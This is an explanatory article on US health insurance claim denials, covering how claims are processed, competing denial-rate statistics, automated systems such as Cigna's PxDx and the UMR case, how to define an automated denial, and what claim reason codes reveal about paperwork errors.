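# Automated denial of insurance claims: how many denials come from software, paperwork errors or insurer policy, and how to find out

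## How a claim is processed and what counts as a denial

A health insurance claim is a request for payment that a hospital, doctor or patient sends to an insurer after a service. A denial is the insurer's refusal to pay all or part of the claim. Denials are routine in the United States, where most people get coverage through private insurers. A denial can leave a hospital unpaid or a patient with a large bill.

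People who agree that insurers deny a lot of claims disagree about why. Critics often point to software. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) assumes that insurers use AI to deny care. *Denied* (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, 2026) makes the case at greater length, drawing on press investigations of two systems. One is PxDx, a program that company doctors at the insurer Cigna used to reject claims in a little over a second each. The other is an algorithm at EviCore, a company that screens treatment requests for large insurers.

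Beck (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, testified for AHIP, the insurers' trade association, that many denials result from missing information and that reviewing a claim again with more detail can change the result. AHIP made a similar argument in June 2026, after the inspector general of the US health department published high denial rates for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay. Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings* lists factors that AHIP thought the inspectors had left out, including missing documents, out-of-network providers and services that the plan excludes. According to Healthcare Dive, however, the inspectors wrote that financial incentives might partly drive the higher denial rates at some insurers. In an earlier dispute, covered in California Healthline's *One-Fifth of Insurance Claims Are Processed Improperly, AMA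 Finds*, AHIP responded to the American Medical Association by complaining about duplicate, inaccurate and late claims.

Some of this disagreement comes from people talking about different points on a claim's path, and some from people using "denial" for different events.

Employer health plans covered over 181 million people in 2024. Many employers pay the claims from their own money and hire an insurer only to administer them, so the company that denies a claim is not always the one that would have paid it. People without employer coverage can buy a plan on the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 set up. Medicare is the federal program mainly for people over 65. The government pays claims itself in traditional Medicare, while private plans provide the benefits under contract with the government in Medicare Advantage. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, mostly through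 private managed care companies.

### From authorization to payment notice

Suppose a patient with employer coverage needs a planned back operation and a three-night hospital stay. The deadlines below apply to employer plans under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA); other coverage has its own deadlines.

Processing often starts before the operation with prior authorization, the advance approval an insurer requires as a condition of paying. The surgeon's office sends a request with clinical notes. The plan has 15 days to answer, with a possible 15 more, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. Software can sort these requests. EviCore's tool does not refuse any itself, according to the House Democrats' report, but the company can adjust it to send more requests to a reviewer, which makes refusals more likely. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*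 (Tahir, 2026) describes how traditional Medicare, which has used prior authorization sparingly, is now testing AI for it too.

After the patient goes home, the hospital turns the medical record into standard codes for the diagnosis and procedures. Human coders do this with software that suggests codes. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that insurers argue providers' use of such AI billing tools raises health costs, while the companies that make the tools blame the billing system. A wrong code may cause no trouble until the insurer's system reads it weeks later.

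The hospital then sends the claim through a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims between providers and insurers. Its software checks the file for basic errors, such as a member number with the wrong number of digits or a discharge date before the admission date. If the claim fails, the clearinghouse returns it as a rejected claim. The insurer has not accepted it for processing, so there is no decision on payment and no denial to appeal. A billing clerk corrects the error and resubmits the claim. Insurers run similar checks when they receive a claim.

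An accepted claim goes into auto-adjudication, in which software pays or denies it without human review. The system checks that the patient had coverage on those dates, that an authorization is on file if the plan requires one, that the hospital met the filing deadline and that the claim is not a duplicate. It also applies claim edits, which are fixed rules that pay, reduce, deny or set aside a claim when its codes meet a condition. For example, an edit might deny a separate charge for a supply already included in the price of the operation.

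The order in which an insurer checks a claim affects which reasons for denial appear in its records. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the example of a claim with a misspelled name. The insurer denies it because it cannot identify the patient. The hospital corrects the name, and the insurer denies the claim again because the plan never covered the service. The first denial looks like a clerical problem, though the claim would have failed even with the name spelled correctly.

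An edit takes some claims out of automatic processing, perhaps because the bill is large or because the codes raise a question of medical necessity, meaning whether the service was clinically needed under the plan's rules. An examiner, nurse or physician may then review the claim, often after asking the hospital for records. Beck's testimony describes physicians reviewing claims at this first stage, but federal rules for employer plans do not yet require it. According to the ERISA Advisory Council's *Group Health Plan Claims and Appeals* (2024), the requirement to consult someone with suitable clinical training on medical judgments applies only to appeals, and the council recommended extending it to initial processing. Even when a doctor is involved, the review can be minimal, as with PxDx, where doctors issued denials without opening the patient's file.

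After the insurer decides a claim, the hospital gets a payment notice with standard codes for the reasons the insurer did not pay as billed, and the patient gets an explanation of benefits. An employer plan generally has 30 days to issue a denial. The notice must include the specific reasons, the plan provisions behind them, any further material that would complete the claim, and how to appeal. Patients can also ask for a free copy of any internal guideline the plan relied on. The ERISA council's list of what a denial notice must contain does not include whether a person looked at the claim.

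### After a denial

A hospital can correct a denied claim and resubmit it, or appeal on the grounds that the insurer's decision was wrong. Often it does neither. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, a cohort study of small, mostly routine services, found that more than two-thirds of the denied claims were never resubmitted by physicians. Cost is one reason not to contest a denial. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) cites earlier research that put the cost of appealing at roughly half of the denied revenue.

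A patient in an employer plan has at least 180 days to file an internal appeal, in which the plan reconsiders its own decision. The hospital's doctor can act as the patient's representative. (Hospitals also dispute payments on their own behalf, under deadlines set in their contracts with the insurer.) The reviewer must be someone other than the person who made the first decision, must not defer to that decision, and must consult a suitable health professional if the appeal depends on medical judgment. The plan has 30 days to decide if the patient has not yet had the service, 60 days if the patient has, and 72 hours in urgent cases. The plan can require at most two rounds of appeal before the patient can sue.

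If the insurer still refuses, the patient may have a right to external review, an appeal decided by a reviewer independent of the insurer. The right covers only certain kinds of denial, and few patients reach this stage. In the marketplace plans that KFF studied, patients took at least 5,881 claims to external review in 2024, out of some 85 million denied in-network claims.

### Which refusals count

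An initial denial is a refusal when a claim is first processed. A final denial is one that still stands after any correction, resubmission or appeal. Most of the confusion in public debate about denial rates seems to come from treating them as the same.

Partial denials make the counting harder. The insurer might pay for the back operation but only two of the three nights in hospital, or for everything except an implant. Beck's testimony counts both partial and full denials as what the regulations call adverse benefit determinations, and the House Democrats' report in effect does the same. A statistician has to decide whether to count a claim as denied when the insurer refuses one line out of twenty. Paying the agreed price instead of the hospital's list price is not a denial, and neither is leaving the patient to pay the deductible.

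Refused prior authorizations should be counted separately from denied claims, because no service has taken place and so no claim exists. If the patient gives up on the operation, there will never be one. Marketplace data for 2024 leave these refusals out. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part that year, nearly 8 percent. Traditional Medicare refused about 23 percent, or roughly 143,000 requests. The higher rate doesn't show that the government is the stricter payer, because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization only for a limited set of services.

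The two columns also affect each other. KFF points out that an insurer that uses more prior authorization reviews more care before it is provided, which may reduce the number of claims it later denies for lack of medical necessity. Its claim denial rate could fall while it refuses just as much care.

### What the rates measure

The best-known figures for Medicare Advantage come from *Medicare Advantage Denies 17 Percent of Initial Claims*, a study by Vabson, Hicks and Chernew published in *Health Affairs* in June 2025. It used 270 million claims from 2019, including inpatient, outpatient, professional and post-acute care. The data came from the vendor Inovalon and covered multiple plans with about 30 percent of the Medicare Advantage market. Insurers denied 17 percent of initial submissions and later reversed 57 percent of those denials. The denials that stood cost providers 7 percent of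 their Medicare Advantage revenue, weighted by dollars.

The 57 percent is a share of all denials, whereas most appeal statistics give the share of *appealed* denials that are reversed. Vabson and colleagues did not weigh the savings from denials against the harm, and they thought the indirect effects could be larger than the 7 percent. Those effects may include benefits as well as harms. Broderick (2025), in *How Medicare Advantage claims denials weigh on providers*, reports that the researchers named the cost of resubmitting claims as one consequence and a possible check on aggressive billing as another. The claims date from 2019, so they can't be used to assess tools that insurers adopted later.

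Weinreb and Landon also used Inovalon's 2019 data, but they looked at three kinds of coverage and excluded post-acute care. They weighted 234 million claims by what traditional Medicare would pay for each service, so a refused operation counts more than a refused blood test.

| Type of claim | Coverage | Initially denied | Initial denials later paid | Finally denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | Commercial | 14.9% | 72.8% | 4.1% |
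| Inpatient | Medicaid | 14.4% | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| Inpatient | Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| Outpatient | Commercial | 12.6% | 52.8% | 5.9% |
| Outpatient | Medicaid | 12.7% | 48.7% | 6.5% |
| Outpatient | Medicare Advantage | 16.5% | 63.6% | 6.0% |
| Professional | Commercial | 7.8% | 46.4% | 4.2% |
| Professional | Medicaid | 15.1% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Professional | Medicare Advantage | 10.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% |

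Medicare Advantage at first denies more professional claims, which are mostly doctors' bills, than commercial insurance does, but it denies slightly fewer in the end.

The choice of method affects the denial rate even with the same vendor and year. Becker's Payer Issues' *17% of Medicare Advantage claims are denied; 57% are overturned* gives the *Health Affairs* initial denial rates as 21.1 percent for outpatient claims, 17.3 percent for inpatient claims and 14.6 percent for physician claims. Weinreb and Landon report 16.5, 20.0 and 10.5 percent for the same types of claims in Medicare Advantage, which makes the inpatient rate the highest instead of the outpatient rate. The price weighting probably explains a good part of the difference. Weinreb and Landon also had to drop a quarter or more of the claims because they could not match them to other data on the provider.

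They also counted any denied claim with a later submission as "appealed", so a claim that a clerk resubmits with a corrected date of birth counts as an appeal in their data. KFF counts only appeals that consumers file, so its finding that patients contest fewer than 1 percent of denied marketplace claims can be consistent with theirs.

More recent data from Kodiak Solutions show a much wider gap between initial and final denial rates. *Insurance denial rates increased in 2025* (employercoverage, 2026) reports from these data that commercial insurers initially denied 21 percent of inpatient claims in 2025 and finally denied 3 percent. For outpatient claims, the rates were 11 and 3 percent. If both inpatient rates are percentages of the same set of claims, about six in seven of the inpatient claims initially denied were eventually paid.

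Kodiak sells revenue reporting software and related services to the finance chiefs of hospitals and medical groups, and its data come from those clients. Kodiak Solutions' *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials* reports that the data cover more than 2,300 hospitals and 375,000 physicians. The sample is very large but not random, and the company has a commercial interest in its clients worrying about denials. Its statement that "payor behavior" drove the increase in 2025 deserves more caution than its counts do.

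The 2019 and 2025 figures do not establish a trend, because they cover different providers and may use different definitions. Commercial inpatient denials appear to rise from 14.9 to 21 percent at first processing, while final denials fall from 4.1 to 3 percent. Kodiak Solutions counts an insurer's request for more information as an initial denial. TechTarget's *Hospitals lost over $48B from claims denials, uncollected bills* gives Kodiak's average initial denial rate across all payers in 2025 as 11.6 percent, including 3.6 percentage points for such requests. Excluding them would lower the rate to about 8 percent.

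Secondhand accounts of the same data can also differ. TechTarget reports that providers overturned 42.1 percent of all denials. Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* applies that figure only to clinical denials, those over medical necessity or missing authorization. Fierce Healthcare's version fits the other numbers better. If providers had overturned 42.1 percent of all denials, an initial denial rate of 11.6 percent would have led to a final rate of almost 7 percent, but Kodiak's median final rate is 2.7 percent. Rates measured in dollars further complicate comparison. Kodiak's final inpatient rate for 2023, 2.58 percent, was a share of the money billed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Rising inpatient claim denials drained $1.2B in hospital revenue*.

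Duplicate claims can account for most denials. In the Louisiana Department of Health's *Top Five Claims Denial Reasons*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, 186,172 of 259,303 denials (72 percent) were of claims that the provider had already submitted. If the insurer had paid the first copy, denying the second didn't deprive anyone of payment. KFF's rate for marketplace plans, 19 percent of in-network claims in 2024, can also include denied claims that the insurer later paid. It omits claims that were denied and then paid on resubmission, which should bring it close to a final rate, but if the provider files a new claim instead, the original still counts as denied even after the insurer pays.

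### Four questions to ask of a denial

None of these rates explains why an insurer refused a claim. Weinreb and Landon found that hospitals serving many poor patients had 18.3 percent of their inpatient claims initially denied, against 14.7 percent at other hospitals, but they could not see the reasons. They offer four hypotheses: these hospitals may make more coding errors because they have fewer billing staff; they may lack the leverage to negotiate favorable contract terms; their patients' coverage may lapse or change more often; or they may bill more aggressively or provide more low-value care. The rates are consistent with all four, though some would make the denials a paperwork problem and others a matter of insurer policy.

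To understand a denial, it helps to ask who or what decided it, what reason the insurer stated, who erred, if anyone did, and who set the rule. The House Democrats' report describes a woman who went into cardiac arrest in 2024. A doctor at her local hospital in Indiana judged that it could not treat her, so an air ambulance flew her to Kentucky, where surgeons saved her life. Weeks later she learned that she owed nearly $65,000 because her insurer had denied the claim for the flight.

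The stated reason for the denial was that the flight required advance approval. The public record doesn't show whether software or an employee made the decision, and either could have checked for an authorization and found none. Whether anyone made a mistake depends on facts missing from the story. ERISA's rules bar employer plans from denying a claim for lack of prior approval when the patient's life is in danger, so if she had such a plan, the insurer was probably wrong. But if the ambulance company's claim failed to show that the flight was an emergency, the company was partly at fault. Either the insurer or an employer that hired it wrote the approval requirement for air ambulances into the plan or its procedures before this patient fell ill.

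The same denial could be automated, involve a paperwork problem and follow insurer policy. This overlap limits what aggregate statistics can show. A tally of reason codes covers only the stated reason for each denial, and a count of auto-adjudicated denials covers only whether software or a person made the decision. The shares of denials attributed to software and to paperwork can therefore add up to well over 100 percent.

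## What makes a denial automated

Almost any denial could count as automated, because software handles a claim at so many points. Even a human reviewer may be reading something that a program prepared. Any figure for the share of denials that come from software therefore depends on how much of the work software must do for a denial to count as automated.

### Degrees of automation

A claim edit can deny a claim without anyone at the insurer reading it. For example, if a clinic sends the same bill twice, the insurer's system finds the first copy and refuses the second.

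In other systems, such as Cigna's PxDx, software selects the claims to deny and supplies the reason, and a clinician signs the denials in batches. The letter to the patient still has a doctor's name on it.

A prediction tool gives a reviewer an estimate rather than a proposed denial. It might use past cases to estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital, and the reviewer then decides when coverage should end. The best-known example is nH Predict, which forecasts how long patients will need nursing care. The reviewer can ignore the estimate, but Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that such tools rarely have data on a patient's support at home, so a reviewer who follows the estimate could miss a good reason for a longer stay.

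Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to read and write prose, can take over the reading. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, describe tools that assemble evidence for medical reviewers, summarize it, recommend a decision and draft the letter. They worry that a summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. If a plan covers a back operation only after physiotherapy has failed, and the summary omits the patient's physiotherapy, the reviewer might refuse the operation without knowing that anything was missing.

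Some software, such as the prior authorization system sold by Cohere Health, can approve requests but not deny them. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, described the system in Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026). The software reads the records that a doctor's office uploads. If they are complete and the case is appropriate, which Covino said happens 85 to 90 percent of the time, the office gets an approval within about a minute. Other cases go to review, which usually takes between a few hours and two days. The software can also detect that something is missing, such as an MRI scan, and request it immediately. Covino said these prompts had cut missing-information problems by 30 to 40 percent.

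Software that can only approve requests can still affect how many an insurer refuses, because it determines which ones reviewers see. For example, the software might approve 850 of 1,000 requests, and reviewers might refuse 30 of the other 150. If the insurer then makes the software stricter, so that it approves only 700, reviewers see another 150 requests. These are probably stronger cases, but if reviewers refuse even one in ten of them, total refusals rise from 30 to 45. EviCore's adjustable tool works this way.

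### How PxDx works

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organizations, later found from internal Cigna records that she had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

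Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks claims after the patient has had the service. For each test or treatment on its list, Cigna specifies the diagnoses it accepts as a reason for the service. Software compares the procedure code on the claim with the diagnosis code. If Cigna accepts the pair, the system pays automatically. If not, it sends the claim to a medical director in a batch of proposed denials. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials without opening patient files, and one said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

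Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system more than a decade ago, explained that an ordinary medical denial goes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so paying the bill was cheaper for Cigna than reviewing it. Batch signing removed most of the cost of denying a claim.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a type of nerve test without review. In an internal presentation, its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. They acknowledged that patients might pay more out of pocket, and Cigna added the test to the list.

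The most widely quoted figures about PxDx are that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica attributes both figures to Cigna documents. For the counts, it describes a spreadsheet that lists medical directors and, in a column headed "PxDx", the number of cases each handled. Former Cigna doctors said the cases were all denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Three directors accounted for at least 264,000 of the cases.

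The 1.2-second average is harder to assess because ProPublica does not explain how it was measured. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take doctors about 100 hours. The busiest director, with 121,000 denials, would have needed about 40 hours over the two months. Since the directors signed in batches, the average is probably the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, in which case no claim got 1.2 seconds of individual attention. The former doctor's estimate is equivalent to a fifth of a second per claim. Neither figure leaves time to read a medical record, so the exact number matters less than whether the directors looked at anything at all.

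Cigna (2023) responded in July of that year with a press release about "media misrepresentations". Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the system automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials are less than 1 percent of all the company's claims. It also says that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically, and that providers in its network should not bill patients for the denied service. According to Cigna, the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and PxDx matches codes without "algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning".

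The two sides' counts are compatible. If 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months. If they were also less than 1 percent of all claims, Cigna processed more than 30 million in that time, which is plausible for a company whose plans cover 18 million people. A system's share of an insurer's denials is larger than the share of all claims it denies. At an insurer that denied 15 percent of its claims, a system that denied 1 percent of all claims would account for about 7 percent of denials.

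Cigna's statement that PxDx is not AI is more defensible than its statement that PxDx is not an algorithm. PxDx compares each claim with a list and sorts it by the result, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare, which Cigna says denies claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code without letting the doctor discuss the decision with another doctor. According to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop payment of wrongly coded claims but do not reject them on medical grounds. The two descriptions may cover some of the same denials. When a diagnosis code doesn't match a test, the doctor may have entered the wrong code or the patient may not have needed the test, and software that checks only the codes can't distinguish between the two.

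### The lawsuit over PxDx

Members of Cigna plans sued the company in July 2023. The most informative ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). All six named plaintiffs had alleged that PxDx denied their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for three of the six. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not reviewed those three plaintiffs' claims. Cigna had denied one of these claims because a procedure code was "missing or invalid". If half the named plaintiffs were wrong about how Cigna denied their claims, patients' impressions are not a good way to count automated denials.

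According to the complaint, the plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that the plaintiffs' own description of doctors using the system showed it had kept this promise. The judge disagreed because, in his view, the plain language of the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

The judge made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did, because on a motion to dismiss a judge generally assumes that the complaint's account is true and asks whether it would break the law. Cigna disputes that account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers wrote that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. In its answer to the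 complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The judge also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to coverage. The main claim that survived was that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plan's decision process. An insurer could lose on that claim even if the plan covered none of the tests the insurer refused.

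The case has moved slowly since. A third plaintiff whose claims had survived left it on August 12, 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. By later that month Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to let the plaintiffs file on October 29, 2026, their request for class certification, which would allow them to sue on behalf of other members. Written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut and shares documents and witnesses with this one. The testimony should eventually show what the directors saw on their screens, which neither the news reports nor Cigna's public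 statements make clear.

### The case against UMR

UMR, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, administers health plans for employers that pay claims from their own money. The federal government sued it in July 2023 over its handling of claims for emergency room visits and urine drug tests. The *Complaint* (2023) concerned UMR's services to at least 2,136 employer plans.

The US Department of Labor alleged that UMR decided emergency claims solely from diagnosis codes. Healthcare Dive reported that UMR used two lists of diagnoses, called "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe". The law instead applies a "prudent layperson" standard, which depends on whether a reasonable person without medical training would have thought the patient's symptoms were an emergency. For example, someone who reasonably goes to hospital with chest pain may turn out to have indigestion, and the final diagnosis code will record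 the indigestion. An insurer can't properly apply this standard using a list of final diagnoses, because it needs the patient's account of the symptoms.

UMR also denied all drug test claims between 2015 and 2018, according to the complaint, or nearly all, according to the department's announcement, without considering whether the tests were medically necessary. It changed the policy only after finding that 98 percent of the denials from emergency rooms were overturned on appeal. Becker's *UnitedHealth to pay $20M to settle emergency claims lawsuit from Labor Department* (2025) adds that in 2019 UMR allegedly changed the code on its drug test denials from lack of medical necessity to a request for more records. A change like that moves denials from the medical category to the paperwork category in any tally of reason codes, even if providers' paperwork has not become worse.

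UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million to settle the case, so the allegations were never tested at trial. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) lists terms including $68.85 for each covered drug test claim, more for patients with documentation, and a new decision on covered emergency claims. A judge approved the deal on March 19, 2025, according to Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). UMR also promised not to use the disputed protocols, and told The Minnesota Star Tribune that they were no longer in place (*UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*, 2025).

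The government's case against UMR hardly depends on software, though UMR is often cited with PxDx as an example of denial by algorithm. A clerk with a printed list of diagnoses, or with an instruction to refuse every urine test, would have issued the same denials more slowly.

### Two definitions, two counts

One definition of an automated denial is that no human took part in the decision. Another is that the outcome would have been different without the software. These definitions cover different denials, but people often switch between them without noticing.

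A medical director signed each of the 300,000 PxDx denials, so none is automated under the no-human definition unless a batch signature doesn't count as taking part, which is roughly what the California plaintiffs argue. Under the changed-outcome definition, most or all of them could be automated, because Cigna would have had little reason to review such cheap claims by hand. Before, it had been paying every claim for the nerve test, for example.

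Duplicate claims give the opposite result. Software can refuse them with no human involved, but a clerk who saw that the insurer had already paid the first copy would also refuse the second. Suppose that software alone issued the 186,172 duplicate denials in Louisiana's figures for 2024–25, that clerks would have caught all of them, and that Cigna would have paid all 300,000 PxDx claims without the software. Of these roughly 486,000 denials, 38 percent would be automated under the no-human definition and the other 62 percent under the changed-outcome definition. In practice the two groups would overlap, since clerks miss some duplicates, but the example shows how much the counts can differ.

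| Type of denial | Did no human take part? | Would the outcome have differed without the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim edit refuses a duplicate bill | Yes | Rarely |
| Medical director signs a PxDx batch | No, if a signature counts as taking part | Usually, if Cigna would otherwise have paid without review |
| UMR refuses a drug test | Depends on whether an examiner handled the claim | No, if UMR's policy was to refuse them all |
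| Reviewer ends coverage after seeing a prediction | No | Only if the reviewer would have chosen a later date |
| Reviewer refuses a request after reading a model's summary | No | Only if the full record would have led to approval |
| Reviewer refuses a request that approve-only software passed on | No | Depends on whether the insurer would otherwise have reviewed it |

The changed-outcome definition comes closer to what most people want to know when they ask whether software is causing denials, but it requires specifying what would have happened instead. When van Terheyden appealed the denial of his blood test, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer then decided that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. So the software changed the outcome compared with an independent review, or with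 a policy of paying for cheap tests without review, but perhaps not compared with a review by Cigna's own doctors.

The same problem arises for software that can only approve requests. If staff would otherwise review every request, the software can only spare people a review that might have gone against them. But Mello and colleagues report a fear that AI will make prior authorization cheaper to carry out, and an insurer might then require it for more services. Some of the resulting denials would not have happened without the software, even though staff issued them.

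The no-human definition is easier to apply, since an insurer's system could record whether anyone opened or signed a claim. It is also easier to get around, because an insurer could reduce its count of automated denials to zero by having an employee click a button for each denial, without changing any patient's result. Laws that require human review have the same problem if they do not specify what the reviewer must examine.

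### What surveys of insurers measure

The most widely cited numbers on insurers' use of AI come from a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of US state insurance regulators. Of the 93 large health insurers surveyed in 16 states, 84 percent used AI for some operational purpose, including purposes unrelated to denials. Mello and colleagues list fraud detection, disease management, pricing and marketing among the tasks AI can support at an insurer.

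They also give the survey's results for tasks closer to coverage decisions:

| Task | Insurers that reported using AI |
|---|---|
| Utilization management, broadly defined | 56% |
| Claims adjudication | 44% |
| Prior authorization | 37% |

Utilization management means checking whether care is appropriate before, during or after treatment. Prior authorization is one form of it, so the categories overlap and the percentages can't be added together.

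These figures are percentages of the companies surveyed, not of denials. The survey asked companies whether they used AI for a task, so an insurer that tries out a model on one type of scan gives the same answer as one that runs every claim through a model. An insurer that uses AI only to speed up approvals also answers yes. The 44 percent for claims adjudication is therefore consistent with AI playing no part in any denial or influencing most of them.

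The survey could also understate the role of software. An insurer that, like Cigna, does not consider its code-matching system AI would not report it as such, even if the system produced hundreds of thousands of denials. Few insurers would describe ordinary claim edits as AI either, though these are probably the most common way for software to deny a claim without human involvement.

Doctors can't easily tell whether AI contributed to a denial. Medical Economics reports that 61 percent of physicians in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association believed AI was increasing prior authorization denials, though the same article later says they worried that it *could*. They may have little evidence to judge by, because Mello and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. A doctor who gets a refusal can see the stated reason and perhaps a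 reviewer's name, but not whether a model wrote the summary that the reviewer read.

### The statement that AI never denies care

Insurers and their suppliers typically respond that people make the decision to deny. Covino told Medical Economics that AI "is never used to deny care" and called this non-negotiable. Mello and colleagues report that insurers often say human medical professionals make the final decision.

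Under the no-human definition, the statement could well be true of Cohere's system and others like it. If software can only approve a request or pass it on, a person takes part in every refusal. For the industry as a whole, the statement holds only if claim edits do not count as AI, because edits deny claims with no human involved. It also depends on what "care" means. Cigna points out that PxDx denies no care, because the patient has already had the test. That is correct, but the patient may still have to pay for it.

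The statement is much harder to defend under the changed-outcome definition, because it is true only if no prediction, summary or sorting rule ever led a reviewer to refuse something the insurer would otherwise have approved. A human signature doesn't prove that. Mello and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses more complex requests without an AI summary recommending denial.

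Covino also said that denial rates have gone down with Cohere's software, because it catches missing information before a reviewer has to refuse the request. This is plausible, and if it is right, the software prevents more denials than it causes. But he gave no denial rates from before and after the software was introduced, and according to Stanford Health Policy, patients and researchers have no public data to check whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse.

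## What counts as a documentation error, and whose error it is

Most of the evidence that paperwork causes denials comes from counting the reason codes on insurers' payment notices.

### Reason codes

The codes come from a standard list maintained by X12, an organization that sets formats for electronic business documents. X12's *Claim Adjustment Reason Codes* has around 300 numbered entries, some of them retired. These five come up most in arguments about paperwork:

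| Code | Stated reason | Two things that could lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The claim lacks information or has a billing error | The clinic left a field blank, or the insurer's system failed to read it |
| 18 | Exact duplicate | The clinic billed twice by mistake, or billed again because it had heard nothing |
| 29 | The filing deadline has passed | The clinic was slow, or it first billed the patient's previous insurer |
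| 197 | Authorization is absent | Nobody asked for approval, or the insurer didn't connect its approval to the claim |
| 50 | The insurer does not consider the service medically necessary | A doctor judged the case, or software found a diagnosis code that wasn't on its list |

Insurers use code 16 for problems on the claim itself and other codes for problems with supporting records. They use code 252 when they need a document before they can decide, and code 226 when they asked the provider for information and the answer was missing, late or insufficient. All three require a second code, called a remark code, because a billing clerk couldn't fix a claim knowing only that it "lacks information".

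A two-letter group code shows who is responsible for the unpaid amount. CO (contractual obligation) means the provider usually has to absorb it, and PR (patient responsibility) means the patient gets the bill. The same denial reason can therefore cost a patient nothing or thousands of dollars, depending on the group code.

Many reason codes don't indicate a denial. Code 1, for instance, marks the patient's deductible. Anyone who counts denials from payment notices has to decide which codes qualify, and the choice can vary even within one study. In *Deep Claim*, Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict denials at two US health systems. They counted 14 codes as denials at one and 19 at the other.

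Insurers also differ in how they use the codes. CAQH CORE, an industry group that writes rules for electronic health transactions, justified its rule on uniform use by citing "extensive confusion" over them. Sometimes more than one code fits. If a diagnosis doesn't match a test, the insurer can use code 11 (diagnosis inconsistent with procedure), which makes the denial look like a coding error, or code 50, which makes it look like a medical judgment. The insurer's choice can change the apparent reason for a denial, as when UMR allegedly switched from a medical necessity code to a request for records on the same kind of drug test claim.

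A reason code does not identify the decision-maker either: software and a nurse would both use code 197 for a missing authorization.

### Four ways to get the same code

Suppose the insurer denies payment for the back operation under code 226 because it has no evidence that the patient tried physiotherapy first. At least four sequences of events could lead to that denial.

The hospital may never have sent the physiotherapy notes, although the plan clearly required them and the insurer had asked for them. People usually mean this kind of error when they blame a denial on paperwork.

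The insurer may also have missed notes that the hospital sent, perhaps because they were attached to the authorization request instead of the claim. Federal auditors have found denials where the records were already on file.

The paperwork may also have been complete. If the plan requires physiotherapy only before planned surgery and this patient had an emergency operation, the insurer asked for something its own rules did not require.

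Fault is hardest to assign when the rule was unclear. The plan might ask for proof of "conservative treatment" without defining it. The hospital sends a doctor's note that mentions exercises at home, while the insurer expects dated records from a physiotherapist. Each side can reasonably think the other made the mistake, and whoever wrote the rule probably deserves more blame than either the billing clerk or the claims examiner.

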